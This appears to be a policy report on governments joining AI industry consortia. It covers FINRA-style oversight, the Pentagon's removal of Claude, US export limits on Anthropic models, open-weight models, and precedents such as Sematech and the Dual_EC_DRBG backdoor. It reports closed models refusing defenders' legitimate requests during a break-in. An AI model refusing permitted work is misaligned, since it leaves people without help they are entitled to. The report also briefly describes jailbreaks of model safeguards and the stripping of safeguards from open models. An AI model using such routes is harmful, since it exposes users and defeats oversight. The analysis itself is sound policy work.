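Nguyen and colleagues compare AI firms that fund their own evaluators to the banks that paid credit-rating agencies to rate their products before the 2008 financial crisis. An agency that was too strict risked losing the customer. SAFA's staff could face the same pressure, especially because SAFA has only three founders and losing one might cost it a third of its budget.

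Aidan Gomez, chief executive of Cohere, a smaller Canadian AI company, accused the dominant American labs of forming a "cartel" under the guise of safety, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026). Gomez accepts that AI needs guardrails but disputes who should write them. Cohere competes with OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, so he isn't neutral, but competitors are also the most likely to notice a rule that shuts them out.

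Hassabis's proposal partly addresses the problem by exempting models below the frontier, such as those from start-ups and universities. Thomas would set the threshold at 10²⁶ computing operations used in training, which only a handful of models on the market exceed. Developers of such models can probably afford the tests. An NVIDIA H100 chip performs about 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second, so training a model at the threshold would take roughly 70 million chip-hours. At $2 an hour, the training would cost about $140 million, and the $2 million compliance cost in the earlier example would add about 1.4%.

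Thomas's plan looks much worse for a small firm that runs somebody else's open-weight model. American firms that deploy a foreign open-weight model would have to pay to test it, because its developer has no incentive to do so. These firms would also have no vote in the body. Thomas suggests that the government could reduce the burden by testing popular open-weight models at public expense and keeping a register of those that pass.

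Exemption may also put firms at a disadvantage. Hassabis expects the title of "Frontier Lab" to carry prestige, and cautious buyers may come to prefer suppliers that have it. A start-up outside the scheme would save $2 million on tests but might lose customers because it had no certificate.

A lot therefore depends on who decides which models need evaluation. According to 李, SAFA would do this by writing the benchmarks, and some people in the industry fear that it could become a barrier to entry, especially for open-source developers. Thomas warns that established firms would have an interest in setting the boundary to their own advantage. Thomas would leave the decision to the public supervisor, but SAFA has no such supervisor.

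### Five design problems and their remedies

Nguyen and colleagues support a FINRA-style body in principle. Nguyen was formerly the NSA's chief AI officer and Tabassi was NIST's chief AI adviser, so they know the agencies that would have to work with it. They name five problems to solve before it opens:

| Problem | Why it matters | Their remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Independence | Firms would pay the body that judges them | Separate the writing of standards, the testing tools and the evaluations; keep industry money out of the standards |
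| National security | Test results could be secrets, and spies would target the body | Agree before the first test what is public, what only the developer sees and what is classified |
| Legitimacy | Allies and the public may not trust an American industry body | Reserve seats for allied governments and public-interest groups; protect money for work on issues such as privacy |
| Access and talent | Firms can refuse access, and they employ most of the experts | Put funding and model access in the same multi-year agreement; make evaluation a stable career with conflict-of-interest rules |
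| Measurement | Nobody has a settled way to test frontier models | Certify developers' processes and monitor models continuously; admit that early results are provisional |

Nguyen and colleagues' proposal for protecting independence would also help smaller firms. If industry money paid only for shared testing tools, Google could fund software that every evaluator used without also paying the people who decide what counts as safe. But they don't say where neutral funding for the standards would come from. None of the five problems they identify is specifically about smaller competitors, so a body could solve all five and still choose tests that only a large company could afford.

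Thomas would fund the whole body through a levy on companies that sell computing power, and those companies would pass the levy on to their customers. This wouldn't satisfy Nguyen and colleagues, since Amazon, Google and Microsoft sell a lot of that computing power and also develop AI. But small firms would find it much more affordable than a fixed fee. At a rate of 0.1%, a start-up that spends $3 million a year on computing would pay $3,000, and a company that spends $20 billion would pay $20 million.

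The reserved seats for allied governments matter most to a country outside the United States. An agency in Seoul or London could object early to a test that its own start-ups couldn't afford, but Nguyen and colleagues don't say whether a seat would give the agency any power to block the test.

### What FINRA's record shows

FINRA tries to stop large firms from dominating its board by reserving seats for small ones. The board has 12 public governors and 10 from industry, and the by-laws reserve three of the industry seats for firms with no more than 150 registered staff, which elect their own representatives. SAFA could copy this only if it had small members, and it might start with just three of the largest AI developers in the world, whereas FINRA covers thousands of brokers.

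The number of brokerage firms in FINRA fell from about 5,000 in 2007 to about 3,300 in 2023. Compliance costs may be one reason. But the financial crisis, mergers and falling commissions also hurt small brokers over that period, so the decline doesn't show that FINRA's rules favoured large firms.

FINRA's record on protecting the public is mixed. It and its predecessor regulated Bernard Madoff's brokerage for decades without detecting his fraud. Madoff had also chaired the Nasdaq stock market when that predecessor owned it, the kind of closeness that worries critics of self-regulation. But the SEC, a government regulator, also missed the fraud despite detailed warnings.

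*The Market for Financial Adviser Misconduct* (Egan, Matvos and Seru, 2019), a study of American financial advisers' disciplinary records, provides the best broad evidence. It found that about 7% of advisers had a record of misconduct and that roughly a third of those were repeat offenders. FINRA evidently let many of these people keep working. But FINRA also publishes the records that made the study possible, and there is no American broker market under direct government regulation to compare with FINRA's.

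Having more public governors than industry ones protects only partially. Nguyen and colleagues describe a worry about "composition drift", in which the public members' own interests change and the board gradually loses its focus on the public.

FINRA's record is therefore a reasonable but not very strong argument for a supervised body. It offers little support for an unsupervised one, because the SEC has overseen FINRA throughout.

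### Could a public member protect smaller firms?

Supporters of joining can reply that a government is the only member with no product to sell. If the large firms propose a rule that would drive out a start-up, the government can object on the start-up's behalf. This is plausible, and an early objection might be enough when the harm is accidental, as with the log format.

It is much less likely to work when the large firms know what a rule will do and want it anyway. Suppose a consortium proposes that every developer must employ a safety team of 50 people. A government with one vote out of 36 could object, lose, and then find its name on the standard. To stop the rule, it would need powers like those Thomas would give a public supervisor:

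- **The boundary.** Decide which firms the rules cover.
- **The rules.** Approve each one before it takes effect, and change or reject it if necessary.
- **The agenda.** Demand a rule by a deadline and impose its own if the response is inadequate.
- **The board.** Veto candidates and approve the budget.
- **Appeals.** Hear complaints from firms that the body has penalised.

The power to demand a rule isn't enough by itself. The US energy regulator can order the private body that sets standards for the electricity grid to propose a rule on a particular subject, but according to Thomas, the regulator can't impose consequences if the proposal is inadequate. The SEC has more power over FINRA because it can add to or delete from FINRA's rules itself.

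Paying CoSAI's dues does not give a government these powers, and SAFA's founders have not offered them. The United States could create them by statute. Other countries couldn't supervise an American body, but they could refuse to recognise its certificates at home, as the European Commission refused to accept ISO's management standard for the AI Act.

A supervisor can also favour some firms over others. Thomas considers the Commerce Department, where the new supervisor might be based, traditionally pro-industry. The plan would therefore limit the subjects on which the supervisor could edit rules, require it to give reasons and let firms challenge it in court. These limits would protect start-ups from the government as well as from their competitors.

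A government member without any of these powers could still help smaller firms by lowering the fixed cost of compliance. In the first example, compliance cost the smallest firm $2 million, or 20% of its revenue. If the government paid for a free test suite and a shared auditor that cut the cost to $500,000, the share would fall to 5%. The large firms would have little reason to vote against that, since they could use the tests too.

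## Does membership make a government dependent on a few suppliers?

A government depends on a supplier if it can't replace the supplier's models, tools or expertise at an acceptable cost and speed. Joining CoSAI would add little to this dependence, because sponsors don't have to buy anything from each other. Most dependence comes from what a government buys or borrows. The US government can also end other governments' access to an American model even when the supplier wants to continue, as it did in June 2026.

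### Three tests

An agency can ask whether it could replace a supplier, how long that would take, and what it would lose by switching. The same product can be easy to replace in one of these respects and hard in another. For example, an agency that uses one firm's model to sort 5,000 security alerts a day could probably sign up with a competitor in an afternoon. But if the new model wrongly dismissed 2% of alerts and the old one only 1%, the agency would miss 50 more alerts a day until its staff had adapted the system.

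Cloud computing is slower to replace. Moving five petabytes of data over a 10-gigabit-per-second connection takes about 46 days at full speed, and the agency would also have to adapt the software that uses the data.

| What the supplier provides | Can a government replace it? | How fast? | Main cost | Does membership create the dependence? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Models | Usually, with a competitor's | Days for simple uses, months for classified systems | Retesting, retraining staff | No |
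| Tools | Easily if they are open, less so if they only work with one firm's products | Days to months | Rebuilding routines | A little, if staff adopt whatever the consortium recommends |
| Cloud computing | Yes, but few firms are big enough | Months to years | Moving data, rewriting software | No |
| Expertise | Only by hiring or training people | Years | Salaries | It could increase or reduce it |

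Membership has its greatest effect on a government's own expertise. An engineer who spends a year working on CoSAI's drafts brings back knowledge that the agency keeps even if it later leaves the coalition. But if the agency sends nobody and routinely asks the sponsors' engineers for advice, it may never hire its own.

### How long the Pentagon took to replace Claude

The US Defense Department, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War, spent much of 2026 replacing one supplier, Anthropic. American defence and intelligence agencies had used Anthropic's Claude since 2024, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). The terms of use prohibited lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. In autumn 2025 the department asked to use Claude for "all lawful uses". Anthropic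 gave up most of its other restrictions but kept those two.

An official conceded in February that the military would struggle to replace Claude quickly, because competitors were "just behind" in specialised government uses, according to Axios' *Pentagon threatens to cut off Anthropic in AI safeguards dispute* (2026). Claude had been the first model on the Pentagon's classified networks. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth nevertheless told Anthropic on 24 February that he had many other vendors, and gave it three days to accept his terms. If it refused, he would label it a supply chain risk, treating it as a danger to national security, or perhaps treat it as essential by using the Defense Production Act to make it supply Claude without restrictions.

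On 27 February President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, with a six-month phase-out for departments like Defense. Several civilian agencies cut off access within hours. On 2 March the health department told staff to "understand dependencies and identify potential alternatives". This work is much more useful if an agency does it before losing a supplier.

The Defense Department gave its own units 180 days, until about 1 September, to stop using Claude. Scientific American's *How exactly does the Pentagon evict Claude?* explained that swapping one model for another on a classified network takes minutes, but retraining the people who rely on it takes far longer. Air Force Times' *Hegseth wants Pentagon to dump Claude* (2026) reported that some military users were delaying the switch and others were preparing to return to Claude once the dispute ended.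 One contractor complained that Grok, a competing model, often gave inconsistent answers to the same query.

Emil Michael, the under secretary who had negotiated with Anthropic, was confident that having several suppliers would make the change smooth. He told MeriTalk that the department had already deployed OpenAI's models and would deploy others. But the change was unfinished when the deadline passed. According to *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (Vincent, 2026), officials expected on 11 September to have all classified work off Claude by October. Qué!'s *El Pentágono deja de usar Claude de Anthropic* (2026) reported the removal on 20 October, nearly eight months after Trump's order.

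The Pentagon could replace Claude, but not quickly, and there is no public figure for the cost. Eight months probably overstates the technical difficulty, because a court had suspended the order in March and people who expect a settlement don't hurry to learn a new system. But few governments have as many technical staff or competing suppliers as the Pentagon.

### Who could hurt whom?

The department argued that Anthropic might disable Claude or change its behaviour during a military operation. Judge Rita Lin, who heard the California case, found that Anthropic had no way to do this. Once a Claude model is running on the department's systems, Anthropic can't alter it, shut it down or see what users ask it. The two restrictions existed only in the contract, and Anthropic had no technical means of enforcing them.

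A government that runs a model on systems the developer can't reach won't suddenly lose it, although it may not get the next version. If it uses the model over the internet instead, the developer could suddenly cut off its access.

The Pentagon's better argument is about planning. In *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, a statement from the America First Policy Institute think tank, Thayer (2026) objects to the uncertainty created when a supplier keeps control over lawful military uses of an essential product. An officer preparing an operation needs to know in advance what the software is allowed to do. According to Michael, Anthropic's leaders had suggested that the department call them in real time if it wanted an exception. But a department with this worry can buy from another supplier, which Lin's ruling left it free to do.

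The government could also put heavy financial pressure on Anthropic. The company estimated that the full set of measures, which barred defence contractors from doing any business with it, would cut its defence-related revenue by 50–100% and its total 2026 revenue by billions of dollars. A country that spent $5 million a year on Claude could not threaten losses on that scale.

Even so, NASA, which had ended at least some of its access to Anthropic's services by early March, was beginning to deploy Mythos in April, according to news reports that Lin cited.

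### Two courts, two answers

Lin put the measures on hold on 26 March. On 27 August she ruled for Anthropic on most of its claims, finding that the government had unlawfully punished the company for criticising it in public.

But the department had also labelled Anthropic under a second law, the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act, and the challenge to that label went to an appeals court in Washington. In April the court refused to suspend the label, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. On 25 September it upheld the label two to one. The majority held that the department "reasonably feared" that Anthropic might design Claude to refuse national security work, according to Huamani (2026) in *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*.

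In October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case. The request was still pending on 20 November, when Morse (2026) predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* that the court would probably agree. The Pentagon lost under the first law, but for now it can keep Claude out of its work under the second.

A ruling that cost Anthropic billions of dollars could have affected the price or quality of Claude for a foreign agency that relied on it, even though the agency had no part in the dispute.

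### Depending on Washington as well

Days after Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5, the US government told it to suspend access to both for any foreign national, "whether inside or outside the United States" (The Business Times, 2026, *Anthropic pulls its most advanced AI models*). The Commerce Department issued the order after officials reportedly found ways around the models' safeguards (Chow, 2026, *US blocks foreign access to Anthropic’s newest AI models over security risks*). Anthropic withdrew both models completely, probably because it had no quick way to check every user's nationality.

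American firms were the first to regain access to Mythos. On 26 June, *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies* (Albergotti and Smith, 2026) reported a partial release. The South China Morning Post (2026), in *US eases ban on AI model Mythos feared to aid cyberattacks*, described the recipients as "trusted" American firms. They had waited about two weeks, while ENISA, which had just joined Project Glasswing, had to wait until September. Some early users of Mythos kept their access throughout, so the order seems to have been hardest on newcomers.

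ENISA had Anthropic's permission and hadn't broken any rule, but it also needed permission from the US government, which doesn't answer to European voters. Joining an industry consortium wouldn't have helped, because an export order binds an American company whatever the consortium's rules are. But ENISA could still have used any CoSAI document or tool it had already downloaded.

There is a reasonable case for fast restrictions of this kind, because if a jailbreak unlocks dangerous hacking abilities, leaving the model online for a month while officials consult allies could do a lot of harm. But the order treated allied cyber agencies the same as hostile intelligence services, and a foreign government has to plan for the possibility that the next order will too.

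### The argument for open-weight models

The main policy argument of the Open Secure AI Alliance, which launched about six weeks after the June order, concerns this kind of risk. When it announced the Alliance, NVIDIA warned that blanket restrictions on open frontier systems "risk concentrating power, dependence and vulnerability in a few closed providers". Nobody can withdraw an open-weight model from an agency that has already downloaded it. If lawmakers banned such models, an agency that lost access to one closed model would have to turn to another closed developer. An industry letter published by Microsoft (2026) likewise describes closed models as "a small number of single points of failure".

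The Alliance's main example is the July break-in at Hugging Face. The company's defenders used an open-weight model, GLM 5.2, after closed models refused their requests. Running it on their own computers also let them keep the attack records in-house. Such records often contain passwords and customers' data.

The US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention had a milder form of the same problem in 2025. It was using the ordinary commercial version of Claude, which refused some of its prompts, and Anthropic had to work with its partners and the government to fix this. A delay like that is tolerable in routine research but could be very harmful during a break-in.

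The Hugging Face case is good evidence that closed models can fail defenders when they most need help, but weaker evidence that open weights are the only solution. OpenAI and Anthropic both offer vetted defenders models with fewer safeguards, and a company already in one of those programmes might have completed its analysis. It would have needed to apply before the attack, though, and a foreign company could still lose access because of an order like the one in June.

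NVIDIA also has a commercial interest in this argument because it sells the chips that agencies would need to run open models themselves. Hugging Face, a member of the Alliance, hosts such models. Other members have given the Alliance tools that may attract customers to their paid products. Microsoft, for example, contributed MDASH, which coordinates several AI agents to find software flaws, according to StorageReview's *NVIDIA's Open Secure AI Alliance launches with 35 members*. These interests don't make the argument wrong, and some companies that mostly offer closed models also support open weights. Google and OpenAI signed an industry letter in July supporting them, although Anthropic had not, according to Axios' *Big Tech lines up in support of open-weight AI* (2026).

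A blanket ban on open-source models doesn't look imminent in the United States. Defense One (2026) reported that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and others had clarified that the administration supports such models. Bessent added, however, that "open source is not open season on American IP". A narrower ban on Chinese models is easier to imagine, and would matter a good deal because GLM 5.2 is Chinese.

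### Misuse and the gap with closed models

The main objection to open weights is that criminals can rely on them too. When officials learned of the Fable 5 jailbreak, Anthropic could take the model offline for everyone. Nobody could do that with an open-weight model such as GLM 5.2, and anyone with enough skill can retrain such a model to remove its safeguards. NVIDIA accepts that people will try this but replies that attackers also misuse closed models. That is true, but the developer of a closed model can ban an account or fix a safeguard.

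In *Can open-weight models ever be safe?*, Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel support openness but say governments are promoting open models while leaving the risks largely unaddressed. They argue that technical safeguards, new standards and better preparation could make these models safer. *Beyond the Binary* (2026) takes a similar middle position, in which governments' part is to regulate how people use the models and to invest in resilience. A government that wants open models as a backup should therefore also budget for defending against the risks they pose.

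An open model's usefulness as a backup depends on how far it trails closed ones. Özcan and colleagues put the gap in performance at about 15% and think it could keep closing. An agency can't learn much about its own work from this average, because small differences add up over long tasks. If a closed model gets each step of a task right 98% of the time and an open one 96%, the closed model will complete 20 steps without a mistake 67% of the time and the open one only 44%. The agency would hardly notice the difference when sorting alerts, because each alert is a separate short task.

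A smaller gap between open models and restricted ones like Mythos would make governments more independent but give defenders less time. Once an open model can do what Mythos does, attackers can get the same abilities without anyone's permission, and defenders lose the head start that a programme like Glasswing gives them.

### What would reduce the dependence?

The Pentagon responded by using several suppliers. This protects well against a dispute with one firm but much less well against an order that affects them all. Suppose that each year a foreign agency has a 10% chance of losing any given American supplier, and there is a separate 5% chance that Washington blocks foreign access to all of them. If these events are independent, the chances of losing every supplier are as follows.

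| What the agency uses | Chance of losing every model in a year |
|---|---|
| One American supplier | 14.5% |
| Two American suppliers | 6.0% |
| Three American suppliers | 5.1% |
| One American supplier, plus an open-weight model with a 2% chance of failure | 0.3% |

The percentages are invented, but the pattern would be similar with other figures. Adding a second supplier reduces the risk a lot and adding a third hardly reduces it at all, because most of the remaining risk comes from the US government. Using two suppliers also requires two contracts and roughly twice as much testing whenever a model changes. A large ministry can manage that, but a small agency might prefer one supplier and an open model.

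Running an open model is fairly cheap. A server with eight NVIDIA H100 chips can run many of the large ones, and at $2 per chip-hour it costs about $140,000 a year. Ten servers would cost $1.4 million a year. Finding staff to run and secure them is harder. The agency would still depend on a chip supplier, and on a developer, possibly in China, to publish the next version. But if either stopped, the agency would still have a model that was slowly going out of date, which is a much smaller problem than having none.

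In-house testing helps a government switch suppliers faster, though it still needs a supplier. An agency that has saved 500 examples of its real work, with correct answers, can try them on a competitor's model in a day or two and see what it would lose by switching. This might take two or three people, so almost any national cyber agency could do it. Testing is also the best available way to detect a supplier secretly changing a model, as the Pentagon fears. The department and its cloud providers already tested each new Claude model before using it, though the tests could still miss a well-hidden change.

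Middle powers could share the bigger costs. These are countries like Canada, France, Japan and South Korea that have strong technical expertise but far less computing power than the United States or China. If five of them funded a joint testing institute with £100 million, the amount Britain gave AISI, each would pay £20 million. That is affordable, and the institute might get access to models that none of the five could get alone. But size doesn't guarantee access, as the European Commission, which represents 27 countries, found with Mythos.

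Building a shared frontier model would be much harder. Seven countries could split the $140 million final training run estimated earlier for $20 million each, but they would also have to pay for failed experiments, data and salaries. They would have to repeat most of this spending when the model fell behind, perhaps within a year. France's Mistral and Canada's Cohere could do some of the work, but then the other countries would depend on those firms.

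They would also depend on whichever country hosted the project, since that government could restrict exports in an emergency, as Washington did. The simplest protection would be to store a full copy of the model in every member country and make sure each has enough chips to run it.

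## What happened when governments joined other industry consortia?

Governments that worked with earlier industry consortia often got something useful, but rarely by voting. The US Defense Department changed the plans of Sematech, a chip-research consortium, by attaching conditions to the funding it provided. Agencies that joined the FIDO Alliance, which writes standards for logging in without a password, seem to have had more effect as customers than as members. Singapore joined the Global Signal Exchange, which shares data on scams, in 2025, but the published statistics measure warnings rather than prevented fraud. The worst case is Dual_EC_DRBG, a cryptographic standard that a government agency probably weakened deliberately.

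### Sematech and the value of shared research

In the 1980s, Japanese companies were overtaking American chip makers. A Pentagon task force compared 25 semiconductor products and processes and found Japan ahead in 12, the United States ahead in five and the two level in eight, according to GAO's *The SEMATECH Consortium's Start-up Activities* (1989). GAO, then called the General Accounting Office, audits the government for Congress.

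Fourteen American companies, including Intel, IBM and Texas Instruments, formed Sematech in 1987 to develop better ways to make chips. The Defense Department contributed about $100 million a year, half the budget. Each company lent engineers and paid 1% of its chip sales, with a minimum of $1 million and a maximum of $15 million.

The Defense Department never formally joined Sematech. Its research agency, DARPA, had a non-voting seat on the board, and the department shared access to the technology. Before DARPA signed the funding agreement in May 1988, it insisted on a more detailed plan and wanted 20% of the budget to go to projects outside Sematech's own factory. Sematech agreed to both. By 1991 about 48% of the budget was going to outside projects, mostly because Sematech had discovered that its members planned to buy less than 40% of their most advanced equipment from American suppliers.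 A Sematech executive told GAO that DARPA had improved the consortium's planning without micromanaging it or pushing it towards military research.

Oversight of the money was less impressive. Congress had created an advisory council of officials and business leaders, but it had not met almost two years later because the Defense Department had not sent the president the names of the seven outside members. A report issued in the council's name in May 1989 nevertheless recommended another $100 million.

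Sematech had promised to restore American leadership in chip manufacturing by the end of 1992. GAO's *Lessons Learned From SEMATECH* (1992) predicted that the industry would only match Japan in equipment by then, and Japanese firms still had lower costs because fewer of their chips were faulty. Some projects failed completely. CSIS's *Implementing the CHIPS Act*, an otherwise favourable account by a Washington think tank, reports that Sematech put $75 million into GCA, an American equipment maker that later closed.

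American chip makers recovered, but the dollar had also fallen, a trade agreement had limited Japanese competition, and demand was moving from memory chips to the microprocessors that Intel made. Nobody has convincingly separated Sematech's contribution from the effects of these other changes.

### How much did Sematech save its members?

*High-tech R&D subsidies* (Irwin and Klenow, 1996) examines a narrower question, Sematech's effect on its members' research spending. It uses the accounts of 71 American firms from 1970 to 1993, only six of which had belonged to Sematech. Its regressions compare research spending as a share of sales at members and non-members, controlling for each firm's usual level of spending, its spending the year before, its age, and industry-wide changes in each year.

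Membership cut research spending by an estimated 1.4% of sales. Members in the sample sold $20.7 billion of products in 1991, so the cut came to roughly $300 million a year, or 9% of the industry's research spending.

Lower spending may be a good sign. Members' spending should have risen if Sematech had persuaded them to do research that none of them would have paid for alone. Irwin and Klenow concluded that it had mostly saved them from duplicating work, which should lower spending because members can run one experiment together instead of repeating it 14 times. They added that these savings don't justify a subsidy, because firms have a strong incentive to pay for such cooperation themselves.

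The $300 million figure is much less reliable than it looks. In *SEMATECH Revisited*, Flamm and Wang reran the analysis on the original data and found that the published table had swapped two sets of results. The figures labelled as shares of sales, which produced the 1.4% estimate, were shares of the firms' assets. The table also showed one of the actual share-of-sales figures at about a hundred times its correct value.

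With these errors fixed, the estimate depends on how much weight large firms get. If all firms are weighted equally, the effect is 0.01% of sales, or about $2 million a year for the members in the sample. If firms are weighted by assets, it is 1.53%, or about $317 million. Flamm and Wang added 46 firms and five more years of data, but the estimates remained very imprecise. They thought Sematech had probably reduced its members' research spending somewhat, but argued that this couldn't settle whether the subsidy was worthwhile. For example, sharing some early research could make other projects profitable, and firms might then spend more.

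Sematech's members increased their contributions after federal funding ended in 1996. This is better evidence that they found the consortium valuable, but it doesn't show that taxpayers got good value, since the members might have funded it without federal money from the start.

### The firms outside Sematech

Sematech's minimum fee was a heavy burden for small companies. A firm with $10 million in sales would have paid 10% of that, while one with $5 billion would have paid 0.3%. Rodgers, who ran Cypress Semiconductor, a chip company that wasn't a member, complained in his congressional testimony, *High-Tech Hoax*, that Sematech's members were 14 giants out of hundreds of chip companies.

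Rodgers objected most to a rule that made suppliers wait a year before selling non-members any machine developed with Sematech's help. The rule was meant to stop other firms from benefiting without paying, but it applied to American companies as well as Japanese ones. In effect, the government was helping to pay for a delay that hurt some American companies. Rodgers (2025), in *Semiconductor Subsidies?*, recalls that Cypress's engineers couldn't see a new etching machine at a trade show because the supplier was keeping it in a private room.

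Sematech dropped the one-year ban in 1991, but members could still order new machines first, which put them six to nine months ahead.

Rodgers opposes industrial subsidies in general and says Sematech contributed nothing of note. Other outsiders were less hostile. GAO interviewed executives at ten chip makers that hadn't joined, and most said they stayed out mainly because they couldn't afford the fee. Their companies had generally benefited only slightly, if at all, but five of the ten thought Sematech was improving the American industry's position at least moderately.

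Three of Sematech's 14 members left in 1992 and 1993, complaining that it had turned from developing advanced manufacturing processes to handing out grants to equipment companies.

Sharing research could also save money in AI security. If ten agencies each spend $500,000 building similar tests for the same AI agents, one shared set could save them up to $4.5 million. The complaints apply much more to restricted models like Claude Mythos than to CoSAI, whose drafts and tools are free to everyone. Firms outside Project Glasswing had to wait while their competitors used Mythos to search their own software for flaws. A government that paid for such a programme would have to decide whether its own small companies should wait too.

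DARPA's influence would be hard to copy. Its conditions mattered because it was offering half of Sematech's budget, and an agency that pays CoSAI $31,500 a year can't expect the same attention.

### The FIDO Alliance and government influence

The FIDO Alliance, formed in 2012, sets standards that let people log in with a secret key stored on a phone, computer or small security device. The website never receives the key, so thieves can't steal it from there, and the key won't work on a fake copy of the site. Passkeys use this technology.

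In 2015 the FIDO Alliance created a membership class for government agencies because, it said, agencies had asked to take part more directly. The first to join were America's NIST and Britain's Cabinet Office. Germany's BSI followed a few months later, according to Biometric Update's *German Federal Office for Information Security joins FIDO Alliance*. By August 2025 the government members also included Britain's National Cyber Security Centre and Thailand's Electronic Transactions Development Agency.

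FIDO's history is an encouraging precedent for a cyber agency that likes the idea of CoSAI but not its terms. It suggests that a few agencies might get a membership category designed for them if they ask together.

It is much harder to find a requirement in FIDO's standards that came from a government member. When NIST announced that it had joined, it praised what version 1.0 of the specifications could already do. NIST also ran the office responsible for a US online identity strategy that made strong login methods a priority. It therefore joined partly because it liked the standard. Governments can't have shaped version 1.0 as government members, because FIDO had no such membership class when that version was developed.

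The government's clearest effect came later, on how agencies should use the standard. The White House budget office had called for federal agencies to adopt phishing-resistant logins by 2024. Many federal employees already had smart cards that resisted phishing, but the cards were awkward for some cloud services and for people who needed only temporary access. According to the FIDO Alliance, the budget office and CISA asked its board to set up a committee, which included CISA, NIST, the Defense Department and the government's main purchasing agency. The committee first produced a guide to using FIDO logins in federal agencies.

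The government benefited from practical help with a problem it had chosen, but it may not have needed membership to get that help. Neither the budget office nor CISA appeared on FIDO's August 2025 list of government-level members. They probably got the committee because the White House could bring a very large number of new users to FIDO's technology.

Governments have also adopted the standard. FIDO Alliance's *Government Deployments* describes a reference system that the Thai agency was building for other organisations to copy. It also lists a British health service login system for around a million care workers, which accepts FIDO devices as one of several login methods. These examples don't show whether membership led to adoption, because an agency that already planned to use the technology would have had a good reason to join.

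Little seems to have gone wrong in FIDO, perhaps because governments and technology firms wanted much the same thing. Stolen passwords are expensive for both, and a bank has no obvious reason to oppose a login that is harder to steal. CoSAI's guidance on logging what AI agents do is a fairly similar case. FIDO is a much weaker comparison for deciding whether a model is too dangerous to release, because a strict answer could cost a member billions of dollars.

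### How Dual_EC_DRBG worked

Another danger is that a government will use a standard for its own purposes. The NSA, which protects American communications but also breaks into foreign ones, supplied Dual_EC_DRBG, a method of generating random numbers that became part of a NIST standard in 2006.

Encryption software needs random numbers to make secret keys. A generator of this kind starts with a secret number, called its state, and repeatedly uses it to produce some output and a new state. Anyone who discovers the state can calculate all later output and any keys the software makes from it.

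Dual_EC_DRBG uses two published points, *P* and *Q*, on a mathematical curve. Multiplying a point by a number is easy, but nobody knows a practical way to work backwards from the result to the number. If the state is *s*, each round has two steps:

1. The generator calculates *sQ* and publishes most of the result as random output.
2. It calculates *sP* and turns the result into the next state, which stays secret.

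This is safe if nobody knows how the two points are related. But whoever chose them could have picked a secret number *d* and made *P* equal to *dQ*. That person could take the output, *sQ*, and multiply it by *d*:

*d* × *sQ* = *s* × *dQ* = *sP*

This gives the next state. The generator leaves 16 bits out of its output, so the attacker has to try about 65,000 possibilities, which a computer can do quickly. The output looks random to everyone else, and nobody can find *d* by studying the two points.

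### How it became a standard

NIST and the NSA wrote the random-number standards together, and the NSA provided Dual_EC_DRBG, according to *NIST VCAT Report and Dual EC DRBG*, a presentation by NIST cryptographer Kelsey (2014). Kelsey acknowledged that, in hindsight, NIST had many reasons to reject or change the method.

Two cryptographers, Daniel Brown and Scott Vanstone, had already described the backdoor mechanism in a 2005 patent application, according to the archived encyclopedia article *Dual EC DRBG*. NIST published the standard anyway. In 2007 two Microsoft researchers publicly explained how such a backdoor would work, but NIST kept the method for another six years.

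Outside reviewers found that NIST had too few experts in this kind of cryptography and trusted the NSA too much, according to Computerworld's *Overreliance on the NSA led to weak crypto standard, NIST advisers find*. An agency that relies on a model developer's engineers because it has nobody who can check their work is in much the same position.

In September 2013 the New York Times reported that the NSA had eventually become the standard's sole editor, according to agency memos leaked by Edward Snowden. NIST replied that it "would not deliberately weaken a cryptographic standard", told people to stop using the method and withdrew it in April 2014. Nobody has published the secret number *d*, so there is no mathematical proof that the NSA had it. But the memos, the unexplained choice of points and the NSA's role make a deliberate backdoor very likely.

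If so, the NSA may have gained a way to read some encrypted traffic, but it also gave others an opportunity to do the same. In 2015 Juniper Networks, which makes network equipment, disclosed that intruders had tampered with the software in its firewalls. Researchers found that the intruders had replaced the point *Q* with one of their own, which let them choose a new secret number instead of needing the NSA's.

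### What it did to trust

The affair damaged NIST's reputation among cryptographers. In its review, *NIST Cryptographic Standards and Guidelines Development Process* (2014), NIST's Visiting Committee on Advanced Technology recommended more in-house experts, more openness and a clearer relationship with the NSA. The Register (2014) reported that NIST needed to "cut ties" with the agency, but the recommendation it quoted was milder. NIST could still take the NSA's advice if it was able to "assess it and reject it when warranted". The law requires NIST to consult other agencies, including the NSA, so a complete break was unlikely.

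The distrust lasted. In 2018 experts at ISO rejected Simon and Speck, two useful encryption methods that the NSA had spent years developing. No one had found a backdoor in either, but delegates from several allied countries no longer trusted the agency's motives, and the earlier affair was a large part of the reason for the rejection.

A similar conflict could arise in AI security. Suppose an intelligence agency discovers a jailbreak that makes a popular AI assistant reveal its user's documents. If the agency belongs to an exchange for reporting jailbreaks, it has to choose between warning the developer and using the jailbreak to spy on foreign officials. It might also vote against a test that would reveal the weakness. Other members would know the agency had this conflict of interest, so they might distrust even its honest advice. The problem is especially awkward for Britain, whose National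 Cyber Security Centre is part of the signals intelligence agency GCHQ.

CoSAI's public archives would make such behaviour easier to spot, but openness doesn't guarantee that a flaw gets fixed. Outsiders publicly described the weakness in Dual_EC_DRBG, yet the standard stayed in place for years because the people who could withdraw it didn't act.

### The Global Signal Exchange

The Global Signal Exchange is the closest of the four cases to the threat-sharing that AI consortia promise. Google, the Global Anti-Scam Alliance and the research company Oxford Information Labs launched it to pool warnings about online fraud, which it calls signals, such as the address of a website that imitates a bank. Google, Meta and Microsoft are members.

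Singapore's technology agency, GovTech, joined the GSE, an anti-scam network, in September 2025 in partnership with the police. It was the first government agency in the world to join, according to GovTech Singapore's *First government agency to join the GSE* (2025). GovTech contributes data, including the addresses of scam websites it has found. In return, it receives information on scam websites and new tactics from other countries, according to Tan's *GovTech Is World's First Govt Agency In Anti-Scam Network* (2025). This should help, because a criminal group can use the same website design in Malaysia one day and Singapore the next.

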